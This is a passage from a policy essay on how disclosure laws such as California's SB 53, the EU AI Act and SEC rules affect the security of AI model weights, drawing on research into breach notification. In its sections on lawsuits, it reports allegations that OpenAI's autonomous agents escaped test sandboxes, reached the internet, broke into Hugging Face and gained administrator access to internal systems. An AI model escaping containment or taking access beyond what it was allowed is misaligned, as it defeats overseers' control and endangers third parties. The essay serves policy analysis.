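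This is fairly strong protection, but SB 53 doesn't extend it to people who talk to journalists. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of them, so the public may learn that someone complained about a developer's security, but not which developer.

### Complaints and lawsuits in California

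The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The group couldn't take the matter to court itself, and the attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case.

California's one large action so far grew out of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, then sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

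According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53. OpenAI itself had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but nobody has separately confirmed that those cases were cyberattacks.

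The case is mainly about models escaping test environments, but it is also relevant to weight security. The state alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Such access may make the weights much easier for a person or model to obtain, although press accounts of the complaint mention no theft of them.

The state has several plausible reasons for not relying on SB 53. The remedy under SB 53 is a fine, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state can also ask a court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits. A developer can still comply with a framework that lists measures even if those measures fail. OpenAI's legal framework includes sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The agents reached the internet anyway, but OpenAI could reply that it had the sandboxes it described and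 that they failed. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead argues that OpenAI misled the public about "strict control" and "constant oversight", which depends on whether the protection worked.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Bonta's office had already said that nobody knew the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. If the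 state is right about the unanswered questions, even a subpoena did not get it the facts within about six weeks.

Four groups, including Public Citizen, also drew up a complaint in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) concerns loss of control over AI systems and seeks court orders, not fines. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would give an outsider access to the company, which SB 53 doesn't do.

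### The European Commission's questions

In the EU, the false number would be in the Model Report that a signatory of the Code of Practice sends to the AI Office. The Office could send the company a request for information, asking for a list of every account that can read each copy of the weights. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Developer B could therefore be fined for answering a direct question with the kind of vague phrase it can get by with in California.

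The Commission first used this power in late August 2026, less than a month after gaining it. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman had confirmed by 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. At least the first batch probably went out by then.

They also differ on what the 30 companies were asked. Borak's report mentions safety, security and training together. Mondaq separates requests about copyright and training data, sent to the 30-odd companies, from requests about safety and security, sent to some of the most advanced developers. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, makes the same distinction.

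The security requests come closer to covering weight protection than anything else a regulator is known to have sent. The regulator reportedly asked for evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and about safeguards for the physical infrastructure. It also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and whether developers act on the evaluators' recommendations.

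The Commission didn't name the recipients when it confirmed the requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, and none had replied when it published. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The lack of a request therefore doesn't show whether the Commission was more or less concerned about a company.

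The Commission doesn't appear to have published any answers or findings since, or to have fined anyone, which is not surprising after three months. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to formal powers when those don't resolve its concerns. This may well get better information out of cooperative companies, but it also means that a company could quietly fix the problem with its 300 readers without the public ever hearing of them.

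### How far an evaluator can look

If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lists what the Commission may ask for, including source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the same access that the company's own employees have. With this access, an evaluator could check who has permission to read the weights file and find, for example, that 300 people do.

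Checks on the infrastructure that hosts a model could miss copies of its weights kept elsewhere, such as a forgotten one on a researcher's server. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises for certain AI systems, but not for the underlying models. An evaluator might therefore see the access list without ever visiting the data centre.

The evaluation also creates a security risk, because each evaluator with access to the weights is another person who could copy them. The Commission may require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's access where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This is sensible, since a company that watched the evaluators could learn what they were testing. But RAND puts logging of access to weights at SL1, and without it a thief using an evaluator's account would be harder to detect. The regulation partly addresses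 this by requiring experts to maintain security protocols, which the Commission must check for before appointing them. The Commission must also look at any contracts between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it formally opens proceedings, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. Businesses that build on a model can lodge complaints, and the Commission must hear them before it closes a case that began with a complaint. A bank that relied on a developer's model could therefore raise doubts about its security. In California, anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but weak limits on who can access the weights don't count as one.

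### What a lie could cost

Take a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of revenue |
| California, Unfair Competition Law, as sought against OpenAI | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus any profits a court orders it to give up | Depends on how the court counts violations |
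| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $300 million |

The EU's maximum penalty is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The EU's fixed sum of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, so the percentage always applies to the largest developers. In California, it would take 120,000 violations at $2,500 each to reach $300 million. That is conceivable if a court counted every misled customer, but far from certain.

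Whether this changes behaviour depends on the chance of being caught. A company that thought only about fines would never buy the imaginary security measure from earlier, which cost $100 million a year, to avoid a $1 million penalty. It would buy it to avoid a $300 million penalty if it put the yearly chance of the full fine above one in three. That is a high chance to expect from a regulator that hasn't yet fined a developer under these rules, and a real fine could be much lower than the maximum because it would depend on the gravity and duration of the breach.

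Companies also care about customers, share prices and recruiting. A public finding that a developer lied about its security might hurt it more than either fine, but someone has to make that finding first.

### What would an auditor need to see?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits, which California and New York don't require. An auditor who only read policies and interviewed managers would add little on weight security, because managers can be sincerely mistaken, as the head of security in the example was in believing that 20 people had access.

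To test that number, the auditor would need several kinds of evidence from the company's systems:

- A search for copies of the weights that doesn't start from the company's own register, since the register can't list a copy that everyone has forgotten.
- The permissions that the computers actually enforce, including those of administrators, automated accounts and anyone who can grant themselves access.
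- Records of who opened or copied the files, checked against the approvals.
- A rehearsal, in which someone tries to move a dummy file of the same size out of the network and the auditor watches whether anybody responds.

Much of this is ordinary audit work, and sampling makes it affordable because the auditor doesn't have to read every record. If employees skipped a required second approval on 5 per cent of requests, a random sample of 60 requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case.

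Finding out whether the defences would stop a gang is much harder. Charnock and colleagues gave the example of David Rein's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal systems, but the people and time involved were closer to RAND's OC2 than to an OC3 gang, and he wasn't trying to steal the weights.

A test attack that fails to break in is also weak evidence. If an OC3 gang had a one in five chance of success on each attempt, a single realistic test would fail four times out of five, and the company could report a clean result. Test attacks are therefore better at exposing bad security than at confirming good security. An honest audit report would state how many people attacked, for how long and from what starting position, so that readers could judge how strong the evidence from a pass was.

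Independence is also a problem. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and one with no ties to the industry may not understand the systems. Even an excellent auditor could report that Developer B follows its framework while 300 people can copy the weights, if the framework allows it.

The federal government has asked for something similar, but only as a promise. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that the accord would voluntarily hold the companies to "robust internal controls". It also includes an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A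 company that never hired the auditor would break no law. A company could make the pledge enforceable by writing it into its California framework, since SB 53 would then require it to comply, and this would be an easy way to show that it meant the pledge. Some members of Congress want to go further with a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters's *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

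### OpenAI's insider and its critics

The public knows more about OpenAI than about any other developer, but hardly any of that knowledge came from a disclosure law. OpenAI's legal framework lists staff screening, logging and other measures against insider threats. In autumn 2026, outsiders twice got a limited view of how such measures work in practice.

One was the hidden recorder that staff found on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Investigators think it had been there since about 28 September. They allege that surveillance footage shows the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room several times although he was not authorised to enter it, and that on 5 October he went in and looked behind the television.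 Company security staff found a similar device in his bag that day. He faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

The case offers evidence both for and against the strength of OpenAI's security. The company found the recorder in about two days, and its cameras provided much of the evidence. But an engineer apparently got into a room that was off limits to him, more than once if the allegations are right. Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to look for documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing cited by The Indian Express, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. Prosecutors have not shown that any recording reached a foreign government, and no court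 has yet tested the allegations.

None of this would count as a false description under SB 53. OpenAI promised to screen staff, and screening doesn't catch everyone. OpenAI also wouldn't have had to report the recorder as a critical safety incident, because it involved neither weights nor an injury. The public heard about it because prosecutors filed a criminal charge. A criminal charge is also how the public heard about a former Google employee whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

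The other glimpse came from staff. Five people told Reuters that employees had raised concerns about security with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. They thought the controls were so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive information fairly easily. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where it tests models.

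OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, that the 2023 hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, which suggests that management took the problem seriously by then and that there was plenty to do.

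The warnings deserve weight because five people gave similar accounts and outsiders have since got into OpenAI's systems. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model, and then reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. But the sources are anonymous, some of their complaints are years old, and people who were unhappy with a company's security are more likely to talk to reporters than people who were satisfied.

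Most of the complaints also concern know-how. OpenAI replied that the shared repository doesn't contain weights. If so, the Hacktron researchers did not reach the weights through the code alone, though code can show an intruder where the weights are and which accounts can open them. Any auditor with read access could check OpenAI's claim in a day or so by searching the repository and tracing which of its users can also reach the weights. The AI Office could ask for the same search in its next request. No outsider appears to have published the results of such a search.

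## Is there evidence that compulsory disclosure improves security?

American legislators have required companies to disclose unfavorable information for decades, and economists have studied the effects. Their studies cover stolen customer records, mine accidents, pollution and restaurant hygiene. None covers model weights, so their relevance here depends on whether disclosure would work the same way for weights.

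### From a published document to a safer file

A framework on a company's website doesn't stop a thief. If publishing it makes the weights safer, something has to happen between the website and the server room. Supporters of disclosure usually have some version of these steps in mind:

- Writing forces a review. Somebody has to ask how many people can copy the weights, and the answer may alarm managers before any outsider reads a word.
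- Readers compare companies and notice which descriptions are weak.
- Someone with power over a weak company reacts. A customer leaves, an investor sells, or a regulator starts asking questions.
- The company improves its security to end that reaction or to avoid it.

The review can help even if nobody reads the disclosure. The other steps, comparison, reaction and improvement, must all happen, because a careful comparison achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. If each had a 50% chance of happening, all three would happen one time in eight.

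The effect also depends on what the law makes companies disclose. Breach-notification laws cover events, requiring a company that loses its customers' data to tell them. SB 53 mainly covers practices and requires reports of thefts only in narrow circumstances. The EU's Code covers both, but companies report events to the AI Office, not to the public. Most of the research is about disclosure of events, which is the kind the American laws on weights use least.

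### Reporting breaches

California signed the first American breach-notification law in 2002, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the staggered dates to compare identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. Their data covered 2002 to 2009 in six-month periods, and they controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

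The estimate has changed between versions. A 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect, according to HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). Another version put the reduction at 5.7 per cent. The later versions covered more years and more states, so they deserve more trust, but an effect that hard to detect is probably small.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from better security. Romanosky and colleagues explain that the laws could reduce identity-theft complaints either by prompting people who received a letter to freeze their credit or close an account, or by prompting companies to protect their data better to avoid sending such letters. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), a review for the Kansas City Fed, emphasises the letters' effect on recipients. If that is right, the 6.1 per cent effect mostly reflects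 what customers did.

Breach counts are a misleading test because a new law makes companies report breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the recorded number rises even if security is improving. Among researchers who have tried to get around this problem, some found no fall in breaches after the laws and others found a significant one.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) separates the laws by what they require. Laws that only required companies to notify customers had small effects. Laws that also required them to notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent. Laws that required companies to report even low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4 per cent, perhaps partly because more letters prompt more complaints. The finding on regulators is the most useful for model weights, because a regulator can act on behalf of people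 who have no dealings with the company.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, studied the age of the web server software used by 213,810 companies. Old software is a fair sign of neglect because updates close known holes. Web servers usually report which version they run, and he collected years of these reports from the Internet Archive. To isolate the effect of California's breach disclosure law, he compared businesses with local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, inside and outside the state.

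The law led Californian businesses using Apache, the most popular server software, to run versions about a third of a month newer than they otherwise would have. Their software was about 19 months old on average, so the improvement was 1.7 per cent. The estimate rose to as much as 2.7 per cent under other ways of handling companies that hid their version number. Among companies with more than 250 employees, the improvement was roughly 7 per cent. The study found no meaningful difference among users of Microsoft's servers, which report their version less precisely.

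Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest, but his figures suggest that even this is generous. He also estimated how the age of server software relates to the chance of a publicised hack. By that estimate, software that is 1.7 per cent newer corresponds to a fall in the odds of about 0.3 per cent. For the larger companies, the fall is about 1.2 per cent. The law may also have prompted improvements that can't be detected from a web server, so these figures cover only part of security.

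In the same data, the average age of companies' software dropped sharply, both inside and outside California, after a serious bug in Apache was revealed in July 2002. Murciano-Goroff had to exclude the earlier months so that the bug would not distort his estimate of the law's effect. Administrators acted at once on a specific, frightening flaw, while a general duty to disclose future breaches reduced the average age of their software by about ten days.

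Breach laws can also change behaviour through their exemptions. Many excuse a company from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites a finding by Miller and Tucker that firms in states with this exemption invested more heavily in encryption. Companies evidently respond when a law rewards a particular security measure, but SB 53 doesn't reward any.

### Do customers punish a careless company?

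In 2014 thieves stole the details of 56 million payment cards from Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests whether customers left, using debit-card sales at 302 stores for 20 weeks around the news. Shoppers near a Lowe's, the main rival, could easily switch, while those elsewhere mostly couldn't. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the 188 stores with a Lowe's within three miles than at the other 114.

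The researchers found no such fall. Their estimate for sales is imprecise, and a drop of 15 per cent would still fit the data. Their estimate for store visits is much more precise and makes a drop of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. The study covers only one retailer, one bank's debit cards and the first few weeks, and stores far from a Lowe's may have lost some customers too. Other work that Hydari and colleagues review found that customers of a breached retailer temporarily spent less through the affected channel. After the theft, Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs but did not mention losing customers.

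Investors react somewhat more reliably. In research that Romanosky and colleagues summarise, a company's share price fell by 0.6 per cent on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and the fall did not last.

Some companies do invest in security after a breach becomes public. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) used job advertisements to show that breached companies sought more cybersecurity staff, but also more lawyers and public-relations staff. It found that heavier press coverage and more online searches shifted this hiring towards security. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that after breach disclosure laws took effect, companies in states with stricter laws, and those more exposed to breaches, raised their cyber-related investment. Insiders also made larger profits from selling shares after the laws took effect, mainly at companies that did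 not raise this investment.

### Describing practices

The closest parallel to SB 53 is a final rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023), which regulates American stock markets. The rule requires public companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days and to describe every year how they manage cybersecurity risk and who oversees that work.

The annual descriptions, known as Item 1C, resemble the passage on weights in a Californian framework. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026) measured the length, repetitiveness and specificity of 3,440 descriptions from the first year. Company size, profits, auditors, litigation risk and the habits of similar companies all had some influence on these features, but past cyber incidents and known weaknesses in a company's IT controls had none.

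Firms that had already suffered a breach were no more specific about their defences than firms that hadn't, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that readers can spot weak companies. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that a company may hold back detail about its cybersecurity to protect itself. But if both careful and careless companies write vaguely, vagueness doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Some earlier studies did find that voluntary disclosures predicted later breaches, so descriptions can be informative.

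Haapamäki and Sihvonen found that investors and analysts barely reacted to the new descriptions, based on share prices, what analysts discussed on earnings calls and how often people downloaded the filings. They may already have learned what mattered from incident reports, but the study can't rule out that the descriptions contained nothing worth reacting to.

The SEC also reacted little. By 30 November 2024 its staff had sent five letters questioning companies' descriptions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*. None went to the S&P 100 companies in the Overview's survey. Five letters is about one for every 700 descriptions, using the Finnish study's count of 3,440.

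The rule may have had more effect inside the companies. In a summary of the study, the University of Vaasa reports that the main benefits were better internal documentation and more attention from senior managers. This supports the idea that writing a disclosure forces a company to review its security. The evidence is weaker than the statistics on investors, because it rests on industry experts' views and nobody measured whether security improved. Opponents of the rule told the SEC that companies would shape their security policies around the items on the form instead of around their own risks.

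The SEC's incident-reporting rules have a mixed record. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* found that companies now disclose breaches much sooner, but that their first reports are shorter, less specific and more likely to need a follow-up. After a year, BreachRx, which sells software for handling incidents, classed 52 per cent of the filings as vague boilerplate, according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024). BreachRx profits if companies worry about their filings, so it may define boilerplate broadly.

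Many companies also avoid the new heading. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified filings by their content instead of the heading the company chose. It found that about two thirds of the cybersecurity incidents disclosed since the rule took effect appeared under other headings, mostly a catch-all for miscellaneous events. Some of those incidents were probably too minor for the new heading, but a count of that heading alone would still miss most of the incidents companies disclosed.

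### Publishing measured results

Disclosure laws have worked best when they require companies to publish numbers that somebody has checked. The Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records. Those records were already public elsewhere, so the law only put them where investors would see them. Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines covered by this requirement with mines that were not.

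The effect was large for such a small change. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines slowed down to work more safely. Christensen and colleagues think greater awareness is the likely cause of the safety improvements, and they point to share prices and mutual fund holdings as evidence that investors noticed.

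Romanosky and colleagues summarise two older cases that fit the same pattern. When American factories first had to report how much toxic waste they released, their share prices fell by 0.3 per cent that day, and the companies with the biggest falls later cut their emissions the most. When restaurants had to display their hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and fewer people fell ill from food. These restaurants behaved better than the cook in the earlier example, who complied by posting that his fridge ran at 12 degrees, but they had to display an inspector's grade rather than their own description of their kitchens.

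Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil tried to explain such differences in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argued that disclosure works when people use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice those decisions and respond. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets both conditions, because diners see it while choosing where to eat and the owner notices when they stay away. A mine's accident record in an annual report does nearly as well, because investors read annual reports to decide what to buy.

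Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic, arguing in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that mandated disclosure regularly fails because it asks too much of everyone involved. Legislators have to work out which facts would help, companies have to convey them clearly, and readers have to find, understand and use them, on top of all the other disclosures they receive. Legislators keep choosing disclosure anyway because it costs the government little and offends few people.

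Much of the argument in "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" concerns ordinary people faced with loan terms, medical forms and contracts, and this part applies poorly to model weights. Only about a dozen developers publish frameworks, and the readers are mostly regulators, journalists, rivals and researchers, who have time to read them all and understand the terms. The paper's objection about what legislators ask for and what companies choose to write applies very well, since a company can comply with SB 53 without telling an expert anything useful.

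### The same steps applied to weights

Writing a framework will prompt a review only if the company can't write it without one. A legal department can truthfully state that "access is limited to staff who need it" without asking an engineer how many people have access. If the law required the number, somebody would have to count, and might find 300 people where the head of security expected 20. New York requires more detail than California, so its law should prompt more of this counting.

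SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute already grade developers' documents, and the Transparency Index grades their disclosures. These grades compare only what companies write. If one company names the attackers it plans for and another names none, readers learn which is more forthcoming, but the SEC filings give little reason to assume that the more forthcoming company is also more secure.

Disclosure rules are weakest at prompting a reaction, partly because nobody can react to a theft that goes unnoticed. Breach laws depend on thefts being discovered, and thefts of payment cards tend to be discovered because thieves use the cards. Home Depot apparently learned of its breach when the journalist Brian Krebs reported it, after thieves had been collecting card numbers for months. A foreign laboratory that copied a model's weights and ran them on its own machines would leave no trail of fraudulent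 purchases. A developer that doesn't expect to discover thefts has less to fear from having to report them.

A theft of model weights would harm people other than the developer's customers, possibly people who had never heard of the developer. A shopper whose card details leak has a reason to be angry with the shop, and even so, most shoppers with a Lowe's nearby kept shopping there after the breach. A company that pays to use a model online would see no change in its service if somebody copied the weights. The victims couldn't take their business elsewhere, and a notification letter couldn't help them protect themselves, as it can help someone whose records have leaked by prompting them to freeze their credit. If such letters produced most of the 6.1 per cent fall in identity theft, most of that effect would not carry over to the theft of weights.

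Investors have a better reason to care, because a theft could wipe out much of the value of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The SEC's rules may also reach further than the laws written for AI, because they cover any "material" incident, even if nobody is injured. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) explains that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the information available. The theft of a flagship model's weights would probably pass that test at a company whose value depends on the model, though it might not at one the size of Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express. Once they do, a theft that California's law didn't cover could become public within four business days of the company deciding that it was material.

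Even attentive investors would push for less security than the public needs, because they would want the company to spend enough to protect its own property. In the earlier invented example, the company bore only $1 billion of a $10 billion loss. Investors may also prefer speed. The Indian Express notes that extra security could delay new models and complicate the share sales.

Regulators are the remaining audience, and Kesari's 10 per cent is the best evidence that informing them makes a difference. That finding concerns reports of breaches, and a regulator can act on a specific breach more easily than on a general description. On this evidence, the confidential reports that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office are more promising than published frameworks. But a regulator can also receive thousands of descriptions and question almost none of them, as the SEC's five letters show.

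Even if disclosure put a developer under pressure, security would improve only if the developer responded with security measures and not just legal ones. In the studies above, larger companies and those under more public scrutiny responded better, and frontier developers are both large and closely watched. The average effect on Californian restaurants and nursing homes may therefore understate the effect on OpenAI. But updating a web server takes little effort, whereas cutting the number of people who can copy the weights slows down research. A nudge that made restaurants update their servers ten days sooner is unlikely to be enough to make a developer accept slower research.

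### What prompted the upgrades of 2026?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since strengthened their security. The timing suggests that the law may have contributed.

| 2026 | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | SB 53 takes effect | Law |
| By May | Anthropic's Roadmap sets a goal of hardening its internal systems by July 2027, and the company moves people onto the work | Upgrade |
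| 28 May | OpenAI publishes its legal framework | Law |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and outside researchers get into OpenAI's own systems | Incidents |
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin | Law |
| August | OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers to security work | Upgrade |
| Late September | California subpoenas OpenAI, and staff find a hidden recorder | Law, incident |
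| Late October | A security start-up gets into Anthropic's internal messages | Incident |
| November | Anthropic postpones its next training run and describes new restricted clusters | Upgrade |

OpenAI's change in August looks like a response to the two break-ins in July. Staff had been warning managers for years, and SB 53 had been in force for seven months, but the big reassignment came within weeks of the break-ins. The account of the reassignment comes from one unnamed source in Reuters' story, and nobody in the story explains the timing or mentions SB 53 or the AI Act.

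The European enforcement powers began in the same month, so the timing alone can't rule them out. They are a less likely cause, though, because the duty to protect models adequately was already a year old, and a company worried about fines would have had reason to move engineers before 2 August. California's subpoena came too late to explain the reassignment, although it may have influenced what OpenAI did afterwards.

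The incidents are harder to separate from new capabilities, because AI models carried out one of the July break-ins and helped with the other. The Indian Express observes that the complexity of OpenAI's shared code repository may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through it. Stronger models had made an old weakness urgent, much as the revelation of the Apache bug did for thousands of neglected servers in 2002.

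Publicity later seems to have had some effect. After Reuters asked for comment on the staff's complaints, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". The word "next" suggests there had been earlier sprints, and OpenAI may have planned this one before Reuters asked. If the questions did prompt it, disclosure worked here roughly as its supporters hope. But the disclosure came from employees who spoke to a journalist, and SB 53 neither required nor protected it.

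Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its decision in November to delay. But a few weeks earlier, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic replied that the data included some business contact details and basic records of user accounts. An intrusion like that would make any company look harder at its defences, even if it did not lead to the delay.

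New capabilities probably explain more of it. The postponed training run would have produced a model for 2027, when Anthropic thinks its models might begin to automate the work of large research teams. No law required the delay. Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, more than seven months before SB 53 took effect, and that decision also followed a judgement about what a model could do.

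All of this evidence consists of announcements, which creates the same difficulty as counting reported breaches. After a law or a scandal, a company has more reason to talk about its security, so announced upgrades can increase even if real ones don't. Real upgrades can also go unannounced. SB 53 may have led a developer to count the people with access to its weights, find too many, and reduce the number without telling anybody. Disclosure would then have improved security through the internal review, but outsiders would have no record of it.

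A proper test would need a comparison group. The studies of breaches and mines had one, but one barely exists here because SB 53, the AI Act and soon New York's law cover nearly all the strongest developers in America and Europe at once. The closest substitute is the handful of frontier developers below SB 53's revenue threshold, which don't have to publish a framework, but they differ from Google or OpenAI in much more than their legal duties. Researchers would also need a measure of security recorded the same way every year, such as the number of people who can copy each company's weights. No law yet requires developers to publish that number.
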